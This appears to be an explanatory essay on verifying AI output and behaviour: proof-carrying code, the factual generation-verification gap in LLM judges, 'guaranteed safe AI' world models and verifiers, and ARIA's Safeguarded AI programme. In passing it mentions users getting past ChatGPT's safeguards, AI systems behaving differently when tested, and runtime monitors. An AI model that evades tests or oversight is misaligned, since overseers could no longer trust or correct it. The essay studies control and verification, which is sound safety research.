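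A program verifier can still be sound, but a sound verifier must leave some correct programs unapproved. This limit matters much less when a program comes with a proof, because the checker then only has to check, line by line, whether the proof shows that the program meets its specification. To get Q accepted, its author would have to include a proof that M stops. Without one, the checker rejects Q even if Q is correct. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee used this idea in proof-carrying code, in which a computer runs a program from an untrusted source only after checking the proof attached to it.

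No proof system can settle, for every program, whether it meets its specification. If one could, a checker could decide the question for any program by going through all possible proofs in order, and Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure. But a developer needs only one useful program with a proof, and can rewrite a program that is too hard to verify. Language models that write code and proof together can do the same.

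The theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program on it either stops or eventually repeats a state, and a checker could find out which, given enough time. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so for most programs the check would take too long to be practical.

### Tasks without a formal standard

Language models also give advice, write essays and summaries, state facts and make forecasts. Symbolic engines cannot check most of this work, because nobody has a formal statement of what the output should satisfy.

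*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who follows it. Ibuprofen helps most people with a headache but can be dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but a checker would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. "Harm" is also a vague term, and people disagree about borderline cases.

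A program can still check parts of such an output.

| Output | What a program can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Whether it follows written rules, such as a refund policy or a maximum dose | Whether it is good for this person |
| Essay | Length, arithmetic, and whether the cited works exist | Whether the argument is convincing or worth making |
| Summary | Whether its quotations and figures appear in the source | Whether it leaves out the main point |
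| Factual claim | Whether it matches a trusted database, if there is one | Whether the database is right |
| Forecast | Whether the probabilities are consistent | Whether the event will happen |

Suppose a summary states that a company's revenue rose by 15%, from $80 million to $92 million. A program can find both figures in the company's report and confirm that 92/80 = 1.15. It can't determine whether the company reported its revenue honestly, or whether the summary should have mentioned that the company lost its largest customer. A program can also look up a cited title and search the work for the quoted words, but deciding whether the work supports the claim requires understanding both texts.

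Forecasts differ from the other cases because they can be checked once the outcome is known. Before the event, a program can reject a forecast that gives "rain and wind tomorrow" a higher probability than "rain tomorrow", since the first can't happen without the second. After the event, the program can score the forecast, but by then the user may already have acted on it.

Better engineering can extend these partial checks, such as by making more rules and records machine-readable, but it can't produce an agreed definition of a good essay. Where symbolic checks don't apply, people have to judge the output themselves or use an LLM judge, and LLM judges often make mistakes even on mathematical proofs.

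### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

Facts are a more promising case for LLM judges than essays, because a factual answer is usually right or wrong. A model may also recognize a correct answer that it couldn't have produced. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this difference the factual generation-verification gap. The paper distinguishes it from the computational gap, where checking a solution takes less calculation than finding one, as in graph coloring. It also distinguishes it from the aesthetic gap, where a model can prefer better writing than it can produce, but nobody can measure quality objectively.

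To find out how the factual gap arises, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts that no model could have seen, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and used them to train eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. During training they tested whether a model could state the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

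The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then leveled off.

The third experiment is the most worrying for using a model as a fact checker. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both. The training text included no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news seldom includes one either. For example, an article about a new prime minister doesn't usually add that sentences naming the previous one are out of date. Replacing a record in a database, by contrast, removes the old value.

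Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models from OpenAI and Google on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. These differ in how much people write about them. The models did best on stock prices and recent events, and worst on lottery numbers. They could verify many facts in between better than they could state them.

GPT 5.4, an older OpenAI model, gave the right score for about half of the basketball games from around 2013. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two people submit different scores for the same game, and one is right. If the two verdicts are independent, the model would accept only the right score with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, and only the wrong one with probability 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. It would accept both or neither in the remaining 27% of cases. When it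 accepted just one, that score would be right about 97% of the time, compared with about half the time for scores it recalls itself.

The model is less useful when it has only one score to judge. If half of the scores people submit are wrong, about 13% of those it accepts will be wrong. Wrong claims are also often close to the truth. On a weekly music chart, the models had more trouble rejecting a song that had held the same rank the week before or after than rejecting a random song from the top ten.

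More reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong claims, and did not close the gap. Smaller versions of a model tended to keep more of its ability to accept true statements than of its ability to reject false ones. Consulting a second company's model provides limited help because the two models' errors overlap. Even on stock prices, where both companies' models were more than 90% accurate, they failed on the same question more than twice as often as expected by chance.

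Davidson and colleagues attribute the gap to training data and methods, and expect both to improve. Models could also look up documents instead of relying on memory. Either change would lower the error rates, but the check would still not be sound.

### "Guaranteed safe" AI

Some researchers want to extend formal proof to the behavior of AI systems in the physical world. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that the only way to control very capable AI with certainty is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. In 2024, they and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues described a family of such proposals, which they named guaranteed safe AI.

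Dalrymple and colleagues start their case with the weakness of testing. OpenAI had people look for flaws in ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests can miss a rare failure, an attacker may be better than the testers at finding one, and a system might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare today's AI to the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade. After engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

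A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This proposal differs from ordinary program verification in using a world model. A program's specification relates inputs to outputs, but "no patient is harmed" concerns what happens after the output leaves the computer. However, the verifier does not need to analyze how the AI system works inside if it can check each proposed action.

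Each component can be more or less rigorous. The least rigorous world model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. In more rigorous versions, experts have examined every part of the model, or mathematicians have derived it from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete description of everything people want. Formal rules for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions, fall between these, and engineers already write them for robots, drones and medical devices.

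A small example shows what such a proof can do. Suppose a controller keeps a tank near a target temperature, and d is the difference from the target in degrees. According to the world model, the controller halves the difference every minute. To prove that the temperature settles, one can use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive away from the target and shrinks at every step. V(d) = d² works, because a minute later its value is

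(0.5d)² = 0.25d²

which is less than d² unless d is already 0. This one inequality covers every starting temperature and any length of time, and no number of test runs could do that. For complicated systems, such a function can be very hard to find, but Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, points out that a neural network can learn a candidate, which a small trusted program can then check.

### A proof about a model of the world

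Suppose a valve in the tank wears out, and the difference from the target grows by 10% every minute. The proof is still valid, but it describes the controller as it was before the valve wore out, and the tank overheats.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof covers only the world model, and the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone can't solve this problem. Even with a perfect theory of physics, we couldn't determine whether a molecule is poisonous without measuring the details of human cells.

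They reply, first, that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that all 1,000 steps are correct is (1 − ε)^1000, which is 37% for ε = 0.001 and 99.9% for ε = 0.000001. The formula shows how reliable a model has to be, but ε has to be estimated from observation, and estimating it for new situations is as difficult as the original problem. A system powerful enough to need such a proof is likely to create new situations.

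People are particularly hard to model, since a model that predicted them accurately would itself be a very capable AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model include a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities to them, and that the verifier prove the system safe for all of them. For example, a self-driving car would have to be safe whether or not a pedestrian steps into the road. This avoids the need for prediction, but the larger the set, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If the set included every possible movement of every pedestrian, the verifier might not approve any driving at all.

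Another reply is that an AI system can only be dangerous on a large scale if it can plan reliably, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. This is their weakest argument, because a system planning harm needs to predict only the events that affect whether its plan succeeds, while a proof of safety has to cover every way the system could do harm. The system's predictions might also come from a neural network that nobody can examine.

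Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an unstated one. But a proof still can't replace testing, because a test uses the real valve and can reveal a fault that nobody thought to put in the model. Proofs and tests can be combined while a system is running. Ammann describes a design in which a monitor compares observations with the world model and a simple backup controller can take over from the main one. In the tank, the monitor would detect within minutes that the difference was growing instead of halving.

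Engineers can improve the models, monitor them and limit the situations in which a system operates, but they can't turn a statement about the physical world into a theorem.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, launched it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

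The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so it made little sense to develop specialized ones. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building tools for formal modeling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects, including one on the supply of medicines, would continue. The page says the agency dropped the round because the programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this had proved wrong.

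Cybersecurity became the first priority. In May 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offered £20 million for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Software suits the method much better than a power grid does, because the proofs mostly have to model code running on hardware, which people designed and can describe exactly. In an earlier program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, attackers failed to break into vehicles protected by verified software, including a crewed helicopter.

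The main obstacle used to be labor. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The teams it funds are meant to find out how much AI can reduce that labor.

Proofs about code address only part of the danger from cyberattacks. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involve methods that such proofs would not stop, such as tricking an employee or tampering with a supplier. ARIA also warns that a specification may be incomplete, the list of expected attacks may omit a real one, and the hardware or other trusted parts may not behave as assumed.

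For this reason, the plan includes an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, the attackers have one week to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The projects are due to end in November 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the call as still open to new teams of builders.
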